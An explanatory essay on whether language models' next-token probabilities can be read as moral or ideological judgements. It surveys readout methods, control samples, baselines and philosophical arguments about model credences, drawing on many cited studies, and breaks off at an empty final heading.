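# Can a language model's probabilities be read as moral or ideological judgements? Interpretation, control samples and sanity checks

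## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer system that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to each word that could come next. Researchers who study bias in these systems often treat such probabilities as evidence of a model's values or political position. Suppose a researcher gives a model the words "Women are" and finds that it assigns a probability of 0.004 to "weak" and 0.001 to "strong". Because "weak" is four times as likely, the researcher concludes that the model is sexist.

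The two probabilities can be accurate without showing that the model holds a view about women, because they don't establish any of the conditions this conclusion requires. The gap between them would have to be specific to women and not also appear after "Men are". It would have to come from what the words mean rather than how common they are. It would have to persist when the prompt is reworded, show up in what the model writes, and fit with its answers to other questions about men and women. Something would also have to hold the view, and it would have to be the model rather than an imagined author of the sentence.

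### What the number is

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a next-token probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

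At a probability of 0.004, "weak" would come up about four times in a thousand draws. Tokens the researcher never looked at receive 0.995 of the probability. One of these tokens is "not", which can lead to "Women are not weak".

Studies often report log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each. The product is about 0.000014, and its natural logarithm is −11.16, which is easier to work with. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. The log-probabilities of "weak" and "strong" are −5.52 and −6.91, and the difference of 1.39 means that "weak" is four times as probable as "strong".

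Many tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token "weak" can also include cases where the word continues, as in "weakened". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) showed that many recent linguistic studies had computed word probabilities incorrectly, and that correcting the error changed measured results.

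The kind of model that produced the number also matters. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Further training on requests and suitable responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. Developers usually add training on people's preferences between answers. A base model just continues the document. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a base model followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

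The extra training does not always change the probabilities much. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how probable the texts of political parties are under ten models. Texts from far-right and nationalist parties were less probable than texts from social-democratic ones. The scores of base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlated at up to 0.99. Lerner and Yvon treat the difference between parties as a question of fairness, meaning whether a model handles every party's texts equally well. Other researchers go further and assign the model a political position. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models predict parliamentary votes and used the predictions to place models and real parties on the same ideological map.

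### Pikuliak's objection

In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, a letter to the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology*, Pikuliak (2024) argues that word probabilities do not indicate a model's ideology unless proper control samples and sanity checks support them. Most of the letter concerns self-report studies, in which researchers give language models questionnaires written for people. Pikuliak reanalyses two of these studies, along with StereoSet, a bias test based on word probabilities. On StereoSet, one model favoured common words and scored almost the same when the groups in the sentences swapped places. On this evidence, Pikuliak writes that "the probabilities cannot be directly interpreted as moral judgements".

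The general reasons come from differences between a model and the people for whom researchers wrote the questionnaires. Surveys depend on respondents being able to examine their own views and report them. A language model may lack this ability, and its answer may simply be the one that suits the prompt. Surveys also depend on respondents having fairly settled views, but models produce text from contradictory ideologies, and a suitable prompt can get them to support almost any statement. Pikuliak grants that people contradict themselves too, but thinks models do so to a much greater degree. Finally, surveys rarely include checks for respondents that answer at random or by a shortcut, such as always choosing a certain position in the list, because few people do so.

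Pikuliak adds that answers to poll questions may not carry over to other situations, and that polls assume a time, place and culture the model may not share. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later supported the point about context. It concludes that the language of a questionnaire is one of the conditions of an ideological measurement, so a result in English is incomplete evidence about a multilingual model.

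These reasons do not all apply equally to probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether models can introspect. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) argues that they cannot, while acknowledging recent studies that reported the opposite. But a next-token probability is not a self-report, because the researcher reads it off the model without asking the model about itself. Gao and Kreiss (2025) note in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that the field tends to regard token probabilities as more direct evidence of a model's internal representations for this reason.

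The same study gives reason to doubt that probabilities provide a clear view of the model. Gao and Kreiss measured the probabilities six models gave to "he", "she" and "they" for a person with some physical attribute, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. In most of the models, changing the framing moved about half of the probability shared among the three pronouns to a different pronoun, typically from "he" to "they". Reading probabilities directly avoids relying on introspection, but they still depend on what kind of text the prompt resembles, so the worries about consistency and shortcuts apply to them in full.

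### Output, association and attitude

"The model is biased against women" can mean at least three things, and showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

It can be a claim about output, that the model tends to produce a certain text when given another. Next-token probabilities are direct evidence for this, because the model samples its output from them. But the claim applies only to the prompt tested. A base model that continues "Women are" with "weak" four times in a thousand may never do so as an instruction-tuned assistant discussing job applicants.

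It can also be a claim that the model has learned an association between two concepts, so that the presence of one raises the probability of the other. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors with male pronouns. This association can cause harm, but a model can learn it without having any opinion about who should be a professor.

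In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) show how much association can shift a model's probabilities without any judgement about a person. They gave four base models sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and measured how much the probabilities of "she" and "he" shifted from those after a neutral sentence about a shop. Then they changed the sentence to "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared it with a sentence about someone walking down the street. Across 124 gendered concepts, the mere presence of the concept produced 81% of the shift that direct involvement did, ranging from 63% to 92% across models. It is hard to see how passing a cosmetics store could be four fifths as good as shopping there as evidence about who someone is, even if it is faint evidence.

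*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test with a similar result. It uses a collection of sentences built around 16 stereotypes, such as "Women are weak" and "Men are strong". Each sentence is gender-neutral in English ("I am emotional"), and the researchers compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as its speaker. In all 33 English models they tested, "he" was more probable relative to "she" for sentences from the male stereotypes than for sentences from the female ones. They then selected 166 stereotypically male sentences containing words like "children" or "family". In the text-generating models, the average ratio of male to female word probabilities was 1.16 for male stereotypes, 0.96 for female ones and also 0.96 for the male sentences about family. The topic seems to have affected the probabilities more than what the sentences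 said about their speakers.

The strongest claim is that a model's probabilities express its attitudes. An attitude is a state, such as believing, approving or opposing, that a holder has towards some content. An ideology is a set of political or moral attitudes that are coherent across questions and guide behaviour. Calling a model "sexist", in the ordinary sense, attributes such attitudes to it. The first difficulty is that the probabilities have the wrong content. If a model gives "weak" a probability of 0.004 after "Women are", that is the probability that "weak" comes next in the text, not that women are weak. A writer might continue with "weak" to quote someone, mock them or argue with them, and a good predictor of text has to allow for all of these. Keeling and Street make a similar distinction for credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition. They think it plausible that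 language models have credences, but find the current evidence inconclusive and doubt that existing methods would measure them reliably.

It is no easier to say who would hold the judgement. In *the persona selection model* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant that users meet. On this view, it makes sense to speak of the character's beliefs and values, but it is risky to attribute them to the underlying model. A probability for "weak" might then reflect a view held by the assistant character or by another speaker whom the prompt suggests. Anthropic leaves open whether further training also gives the system goals beyond those of the characters.

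### Control samples, baselines and sanity checks

A control sample is a test item changed in one respect so that the suspected attitude predicts a different result and a rival cause predicts the same one. For example, "Men are weak" can serve as a control for "Women are weak". The two form a minimal pair, meaning they are identical except for the feature under study. If "weak" is more probable than "strong" by the same margin after both "Women are" and "Men are", the margin is no evidence of a view about women in particular.

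A baseline is the score that a trivial respondent would get. A student who scores 27% on an exam with four options per question has shown very little knowledge, because guessing yields 25% on average. Comparison with a baseline can also cast doubt on a whole way of interpreting model probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether model probabilities match those implied by the numbers in a text, and found that the models generally did worse than simple baselines. Word order and word frequency heavily influenced the results.

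A model may favour "he" in every sentence, so it is useful to compare its gender preference for a stereotype with its general habit. Pikuliak and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the ratio for a single stereotype and compare stereotypes with one another instead. *EuroGEST* (2025), which extends their test to more languages, estimates a default masculine rate and measures departures from it. If the default is 0.6 and the rate for sentences about women being neat is 0.45, the lean towards the stereotype is 0.15.

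A sanity check is a test that a measure must pass before anyone interprets its results, just as a kitchen scale should read zero when empty before anyone uses it. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), a study of attitudes to gender-neutral language, first checked that reformed wording became more probable after a prompt describing a progressive speaker than after one describing a conservative speaker. All nine models passed for job titles, but two failed for pronouns and were excluded from the pronoun analysis. Passing shows only that the measure responds to politics in the expected direction, not which politics, if any, the model holds.

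### From the number to an ideology

Inferring an ideology from a probability takes several steps, and at each one something other than an attitude could have produced the result. Three more terms help describe these steps. A readout is the rule a study uses to turn model output into a score, such as subtracting one log-probability from another. A response-form bias is a model's tendency to favour an answer because of its order, label or wording. A stance is the part of a model's answers that stays the same when order, label and wording vary.

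| Step in the inference | What else could explain the result | What tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| The readout captures the model's answer | Errors with multi-token words; most of the probability lies on other answers | Recompute word probabilities; report how much probability the chosen words cover |
| The score depends on the group and on meaning | Common words win; every group gets the same treatment | Match words for frequency; swap the group |
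| The score reflects the question | Response-form bias | Vary order, labels and wording |
| The score carries information | A respondent that ignores the question would score the same | Compare with a baseline |
| The score matches what the model writes | Probabilities and written answers diverge | Collect both for the same items |
| The stance persists | The prompt called up one character, language or task | Repeat the test across all three |
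| The stance depends on moral content | Surface cues drive the answer | Change the model's internal representations and watch the answer |
| The stance is an attitude, and part of an ideology | A stable pattern with no holder, or with no links to other views | Philosophical argument; tests of coherence and behaviour |

How much of the chain a study needs depends on what it claims. A claim about output under one fixed prompt needs only a sound readout. A claim that the model associates women with weakness also has to hold up under the group swap, the changes of form and the comparison with the baseline. Calling the model sexist requires the whole chain. If a link fails, the score is no longer evidence for an attitude, but the failure does not show that the attitude is absent. A model could favour "weak" equally after "Women are" and "Men are" and still give women worse advice about salaries,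 which a test of two words would miss.

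## How token probabilities are turned into moral and political scores

A readout converts the probabilities a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary into one number per question. Studies differ in which tokens they keep and how they combine their probabilities, and two reasonable rules can produce quite different scores from the same output.

Researchers use token probabilities for practical reasons. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, point out that querying a model is faster and cheaper than surveying people, and that an unchanged model gives reproducible results. Reading probabilities directly also avoids sampling noise. If a model would answer "yes" 75% of the time, an estimate from ten sampled answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while the token probabilities give the figure in a single run. Chen, Elderson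 Nosti and colleagues use probabilities because they also show how strong a preference is, which a bare vote for or against a proposal doesn't.

### Answer letters

The best-known readout comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls it the de facto standard and lists later studies that used similar methods for international opinion surveys and moral questions.

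Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, and gave them to nine models one at a time. Each prompt listed the options with letters and stopped where the answer would come. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, ignored every other token and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. With two options, the formula is:

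share of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

They left the option to refuse out of this calculation and measured it separately, as its share of the total for all the letters.

They wanted a whole distribution to compare with the distribution of people's answers. Their measure of agreement accounts for the order that survey options usually have. Suppose four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone surveyed picks the first. A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away out of a possible three, so its agreement is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that puts all its probability on the last option scores 0.

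Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models. Several OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closer to liberals than to conservatives, but the differences were small. For one of them, text-davinci-003, agreement was 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative respondents, and on religion it was closer to conservatives. The study uses models' "opinions" as shorthand. A footnote explains that the researchers do not think models have opinions of their own, and treat the answers as reflecting the people involved in designing the models.

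The readout assumes that the model connects each letter with the text of its option, and that the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful even when the model is unlikely to answer with a letter.

### What renormalising hides

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03 and "B" a probability of 0.01. Renormalising over these two tokens gives 75% for A and 25% for B, an apparently clear preference based on only 4% of the model's probability. The other 96% of the time, the model would begin its answer with another token, perhaps "I", "Both" or "It", and some of those answers could favour B.

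The table compares this case with two others, using three common ways of scoring them.

| P(A) | P(B) | All other tokens | Renormalised share of A | P(A) minus P(B) | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 75% | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 75% | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 51% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The first two rows have the same renormalised share and the same difference in log-probability, although in the second row the model nearly always answers with a letter. The plain difference in probability is not the same for these two rows, but it is the same for the first row and the third, where the model always answers with a letter and is almost evenly split. None of the three scores shows both how often the model answers in the expected form and which way it leans when it does, so a study needs to report the total probability of the chosen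 tokens alongside the score.

Santurkar and colleagues checked this total and call the check necessary. The letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, and considerably more in models trained on human feedback. This is reassuring about the typical question, but many questions could still look like the first row when the average is 30%.

The researchers also had to handle missing probabilities, because the providers' interfaces returned only the most probable tokens, up to 100 for OpenAI's models and 10 for those of AI21 Labs. If a letter was not on the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had. When two letters are both missing, this rule gives them the same value, so the readout shows an even split between them even if the model gave one a higher probability.

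### "For" and "against" on parliamentary motions

Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues replaced survey questions with real votes. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with how the parties voted. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, since the rest often contains persuasive language. They instructed the model to vote using only "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option for the Spanish motions.

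The study calculates a model's ideological position from its votes, without using the size of the probabilities. The researchers turned off random sampling, so each model gave its most probable answer. Political scientists had rated the parties on two scales, one for economic policy and one for cultural issues. The researchers fitted a regression to predict these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models scored mostly centre-left on the economic scale, with some variation between countries.

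The probabilities come in as a separate score for certainty:

certainty = max(P(for), P(against)) / (P(for) + P(against))

The score is the larger of the model's two probabilities, so it runs from 0.5, for an even split, to 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored close to 1 on most motions, while the older Llama 2 scored much lower. Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues suggest that the high scores reflect strong and stable ideological commitments. The score alone can't support this, because firm support and firm opposition get the same value. A model that gave "for" a probability near 1 on every motion would score as high as one that firmly followed a party's positions.

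The formula also renormalises over the two permitted words, which is harmless only if the model rarely outputs anything else. The study's main text reports that the models consistently answered with those two words, but its appendix reports that 14.92% of Mistral-7B's answers to the Dutch motions were unusable. The rate was close to zero for the other models.

The regression also implicitly assumes that votes follow a coherent pattern. Parties' votes do, and when the researchers tested the regression on parties left out of the fitting, votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert ratings. But the regression will produce a position for any series of votes, including an incoherent one.

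Another experiment in the study avoids this assumption by comparing each model with itself. When the prompt attributed a motion to a right-wing party such as the Dutch PVV or the Spanish Vox, most models became less likely to support it, even though the motion's text was unchanged. This is fairly direct evidence that party names affect the output, however one interprets the models' positions on the map.

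### Lists of approving and disapproving words

Other studies do not offer the model any options and look at whether it continues with a word of approval. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The score is a difference between two sums:

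score = sum of P(approving words) − sum of P(disapproving words)

If the approving words, "right" and "acceptable", have a combined probability of 0.10 and the only disapproving word, "wrong", has a probability of 0.25, the score is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which counts as disapproval.

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) had already used word lists to place models politically. For models that fill in a blank, it took the ten most probable words and added up the probabilities of those that express agreement and those that express disagreement. The larger total decided the answer. It then rescaled the two totals to add up to 1 and used a gap of 0.3 between them as the threshold for "strongly". Totals of 0.12 for agreement and 0.06 for disagreement become 0.67 and 0.33, so they would count as strong agreement even though 82% of the probability is on other words.

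A list accepts more answers than a pair of letters, but someone has to choose the words, and the method relies on them covering both sides equally well. The lists in that study contain 24 words for agreement and 22 for disagreement. They include "agrees" but not "disagrees", and "rejects" but not "reject", so any probability a model gives to "reject" is not counted as disagreement. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) compared models' moral scores with surveys from many cultures and found that the choice of words substantially affected the results. Most of the correlations with the survey answers were negative.

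Scoring with a word list also considers only the first word of an answer. "Wrong only if someone gets hurt" therefore counts as disapproval, and "not wrong" counts as neither approval nor disapproval unless the list accounts for "not".

### Counting sampled answers

Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. Researchers can then ask the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer as an estimate:

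share of A = answers that mean A / all valid answers

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) studied how far models' political answers shift with context. For most models they read the probability of "yes" directly, but for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano they ran each question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers, which can only be a multiple of 10%. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to its maximum. At a temperature of 1, answers come up as often as the model's probabilities imply, and higher settings make the frequencies more even. At 2, for example, two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 come up 75% and 25% of the time. These frequencies are therefore not comparable with the probabilities read directly from the other models.

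Bianchi and colleagues scored the answers in two ways, by counting the questions on which "yes" was more probable than "no" and by averaging the probability of "yes". When they instructed models to take a left-wing or right-wing position, the count changed markedly for Gemma 2 and the two GPT-5 models, but the average changed much less. A count can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on every question and the probability of "no" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the count goes from none of the questions to all of them, while the average rises by only 0.02.

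The count has the opposite weakness, because it ignores large differences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) takes the most frequent answer to each question and reports the share of these answers that point towards a given political position, averaged over 300 combinations of settings. Random answers would score 0.50. Averaging over so many settings limits the effect of any one unusual prompt, but an answer that is only narrowly the most frequent still counts as much as one the model gives every time.

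### An early survey of moral choices

The survey by Scherrer and colleagues is the most careful early attempt to deal with these problems. Its results are dated, because they describe 28 models as they were in May and June 2023, but its definition of a model's choice is still useful.

Each item describes a situation and offers two actions. The researchers based the items on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not cheat". They made one set of clear cases and one of ambiguous cases. For the clear cases, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action follows a rule and the other breaks it. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent items, and three annotators judged whether one action was clearly better. This left 687 scenarios. In one, a driver approaching a pedestrian can wait or accelerate.

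For the ambiguous cases, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand and gave them as examples to an older OpenAI model, which generated a pool of 2,000. They kept 680, including one in which a terminally ill mother asks her child for help to end her life. The annotators did not judge whether these cases were balanced, so only the researchers checked that they were ambiguous. The paper gives the total for both sets as 1,767, but they add up to 1,367.

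A model can express the same choice in many ways. "A", "I would choose option A" and a repetition of the action itself all mean the same thing. Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the action likelihood as the total probability of every answer that expresses an action:

likelihood of an action = sum of P(answer) over all answers that express it

Nobody can list all these answers, and several providers hid the probabilities, so the researchers estimated the likelihood by sampling. They asked each question in three forms, which had the model choose A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or say yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. Reversing the order of the actions in each form made six versions. Each model answered every version five times for clear cases and ten times for ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1. A program matched each answer to an action by looking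 for the expected text, common variations of it, and words with the same stem. The marginal action likelihood is the average of the estimated likelihoods over the six versions.

This readout catches answers that a search for two letters would miss, but it still pushes models to choose, because the prompt told them not to begin with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". The researchers excluded answers that matched neither action, and if a version produced no valid answers, they recorded a likelihood of 0.5. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01 and everything else 0.96, and none of the other answers expresses a choice, ten samples would contain no valid answer about two times in three. The model would then be scored as if it were evenly split between the two actions.

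The study measures uncertainty with entropy. With two actions, entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same one and 1 if it splits evenly, and a split of 80% to 20% gives about 0.7. A model that splits evenly overall might be evenly split on every version of the question, or it might always pick whichever action comes first, so that it is completely certain each time but reverses its choice when the order changes.

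Scherrer and colleagues separate these cases by measuring the average entropy within each version and the consistency across versions. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each version and the answers to all versions combined. The model that is always split scores 1 on both measures, while the model that always picks the first action scores 0 on both. The entropy of the combined answers equals the average entropy within versions plus 1 minus the consistency, so the two measures separate uncertainty within versions from disagreement between them.

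In the clear cases, most models favoured the action that people preferred. Some of the smallest models were much less certain. The small OpenAI models gave confident answers, but these changed with the order or form of the question, while the small models from Google and the research project BigScience were consistent but undecided. Several models also favoured cheating in sports and games. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that 11 of the 28 models would fake a foul in basketball. Shi and Scherrer speculate that text about people doing this is common in the training data. If so, these answers may reflect how often people write about faking fouls rather than approval of it.

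In the ambiguous cases, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected, but a few had firm preferences. GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between each pair, compared with at most 0.28 with the open models. All four strongly preferred to refuse the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to cases without an obvious answer.

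Shi and Scherrer interpret answers that are both certain and consistent as a sign of a fixed opinion. Such answers are good evidence of a stance because they stay the same when the order and form change, although the study used only English and three forms of question. Treating a stance as an opinion requires a further argument.

### A moral direction in sentence representations

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) computes moral scores from how BERT represents sentences, without using the probability of any answer. BERT is an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. A version of it turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers made embeddings of questions like "Should I lie?", using verbs they had selected as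 positive, neutral or negative. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these embeddings varied most. An action's moral score is its position along this direction, rescaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

The scores correlated strongly with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. They also reflected context to some extent, since "killing time" scored 0.4. Other scores were far from people's answers. For example, "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants' answers came to 0.8 on the same scale.

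The direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation in the embeddings. When the researchers started from randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best, so the direction's moral character depended partly on which verbs they selected. Schramowski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the people who wrote BERT's training text, and do not claim that BERT understands morality.

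A probability readout measures what the model would produce next, whereas a moral direction measures how it represents a sentence. A model could represent cruel and kind actions very differently without this affecting what it writes. The two kinds of score can also conflict. Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill in the blank in sentences of the form "Harming strangers is a ___ behaviour". After they removed "common" as too general, the most probable words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". On the moral direction, however, harming strangers scored −1, the same as killing people.

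## What would make a probability a judgement

Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 after "Eating meat is". A readout based on word lists would score this as disapproval of eating meat, but the probability has at least four possible interpretations, two of which attribute no judgement to the model.

Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 60% after "Eating meat is". On the credence reading, the model is 60% confident that eating meat is wrong. On the severity reading, it treats eating meat as moderately wrong, perhaps worse than breaking a promise but not as bad as torturing a pet. On the forecast reading, it predicts that 60% of the people likely to write "Eating meat is" would continue with "wrong". On the word reading, the probability is high mostly because "wrong" is a common word that often follows "is".

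Confidence that an action is wrong is easy to confuse with how wrong the action is. Someone might be 99% sure that stealing a pen from the office is wrong, but think it hardly matters. The same person might be only 60% sure that eating meat is wrong, but think that if it is, it is very seriously wrong. A study that ranked actions by the probability of "wrong" and treated the ranking as one of severity would rate stealing the pen as worse than eating meat.

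A forecast can also look like a credence. If 60 out of 100 writers are certain that eating meat is wrong and the other 40 are certain that it is fine, the best forecast for "wrong" is 0.6, although none of them is 60% confident. If all 100 are 60% confident that it is wrong, many of them will write "probably wrong" or "complicated", and the probability of "wrong" as the next word could be quite low. For a base model, which Anthropic describes as a predictive model of its training text, the forecast reading follows directly from how it learned. Its forecasts are about the people who wrote that text, who are not a representative sample of humanity.

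| Reading | What 0.6 measures | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | Confidence in a moral claim | A good argument, or new facts about animals |
| Severity | How bad the act is | Making the act worse, for example by adding suffering |
| Forecast | What likely writers would put next | Describing the writer as a butcher or a vegan |
| Word | How readily "wrong" comes up | Replacing it with a synonym such as "immoral" |

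These tests overlap. An argument against eating meat could raise the probability because it gives the model a reason, or because texts that contain such arguments tend to end by condemning meat.

### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models. Their examples are factual, such as whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, but most of their reasoning applies to moral claims too.

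Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The attributions concern films or cities, not which token comes next, so they are not shorthand for next-token probabilities. Many researchers also want more than a number that is useful in practice. They want models to report their own confidence honestly, which they distinguish from imitating a person whose confidence is well judged. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, use "opinions" as shorthand, so their survey results would stand even if models had no opinions, whereas a literal claim that a model is sexist would fail in that case.

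Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. By credences they mean real mental states that, together with an agent's desires, cause its behaviour, not quantities that an economist calculates from its choices. Their main argument is that such states would explain what models can do. For example, a model that navigates a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead rely on learned patterns in language.

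Researchers have trained probes, which are small separate networks that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones better than chance. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but this does not make it a belief. If a model tended to want things that are true, its desires would contain the same information. Even a state that resembles belief might not come in degrees.

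Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that current methods may fail to measure credences, or degrees of belief, even if models have them. When a researcher asks a model how confident it is, its reply is sampled from several possible ones. Repeating the question produces a distribution of answers. Keeling and Street accept that this distribution is undistorted if the researcher samples from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1, but they see no explanation of why an answer's frequency should match a credence. With these settings, the frequencies approach the model's own probabilities for the answers, so repeated sampling is no better justified as a measure of credence than reading those probabilities directly.

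To read a credence from probabilities, a researcher needs a rule that connects tokens with propositions. Keeling and Street consider three such rules. Suppose a model is asked "Is eating meat wrong?" and assigns these probabilities to the first word of its answer: 0.30 to "yes", 0.06 to "absolutely", 0.24 to "no", 0.25 to "probably" and 0.15 to everything else.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
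| Probability of "yes" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of all affirmative words | 0.30 + 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Affirmative share of affirmative and negative words | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) | 0.60 |

Counting only "yes" arbitrarily ignores "absolutely". Adding up the affirmative words includes it, but the totals for and against then sum to 0.60 instead of 1, because other words receive the rest of the probability. Dividing the affirmative total by 0.60 corrects for this but leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. The word "probably" indicates one degree of confidence and its probability of 0.25 another, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. The probabilities also change when the question is reworded, and no wording is uniquely correct.

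The argument is strong against anyone who reads 0.60 as an exact degree of belief. However, all three rules equate a credence with a probability, and a study may need less than that. A score could be useful if it were higher for claims in which the model had more confidence, just as an unmarked thermometer can show which of two rooms is warmer. Keeling and Street's argument doesn't rule this out, but a researcher would need to support it with more evidence than getting the same score twice.

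### Belief and training for truth

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defends the credence reading for some models but not others. It assumes that a model's internal states represent the world, which is itself controversial. But not every representation is a belief. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, while someone who only imagines it has made no mistake. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

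Training adjusts a base model's internal states to predict how text continues, so the standard for them is good prediction rather than truth. A model might build a picture of the world to make these predictions, but if a simpler, false picture led to better ones, its falsity would not count against it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs. On their account, a base model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 after "Eating meat is" has no credence for that number to measure.

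A model's internal states can be beliefs if further training makes truth part of their function. If the people who rate the model's answers reward truthfulness, training on their ratings selects internal states partly because they contribute to true answers. Connecting the model to the world through a camera could have the same effect, as could training it on text chosen for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the states' function would still only be to predict it.

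A model with beliefs ought to be coherent. It should not believe both a claim and its negation, and its credences in the two should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a proof of this by the philosopher James Joyce. The proof measures inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding up the squares. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong". One claim is true and the other false, so the inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either case. Credences of 0.5 in both would be coherent and would lower the inaccuracy to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whichever claim is true. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is less inaccurate whichever claims are true.

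It remains to get from tokens to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a rule they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim, and adds up the probabilities of all answers that assent, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". The researcher does the same for answers that dissent. The credence is then:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

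Using only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation, and researchers would have to check how good it is for each model.

This is the same ratio that Keeling and Street reject for leaving out words like "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out expressions of confidence on purpose. A model should answer "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and they want to check whether it follows this rule. The check would be circular if the credence were partly calculated from such answers.

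The rule does not support treating the probabilities of the words after "Eating meat is" as credences, because it requires a question to which the model can assent, and completing a sentence is not assent. A claim about a model's moral confidence therefore needs a different prompt, which could easily produce different numbers.

### Does the argument extend to moral claims?

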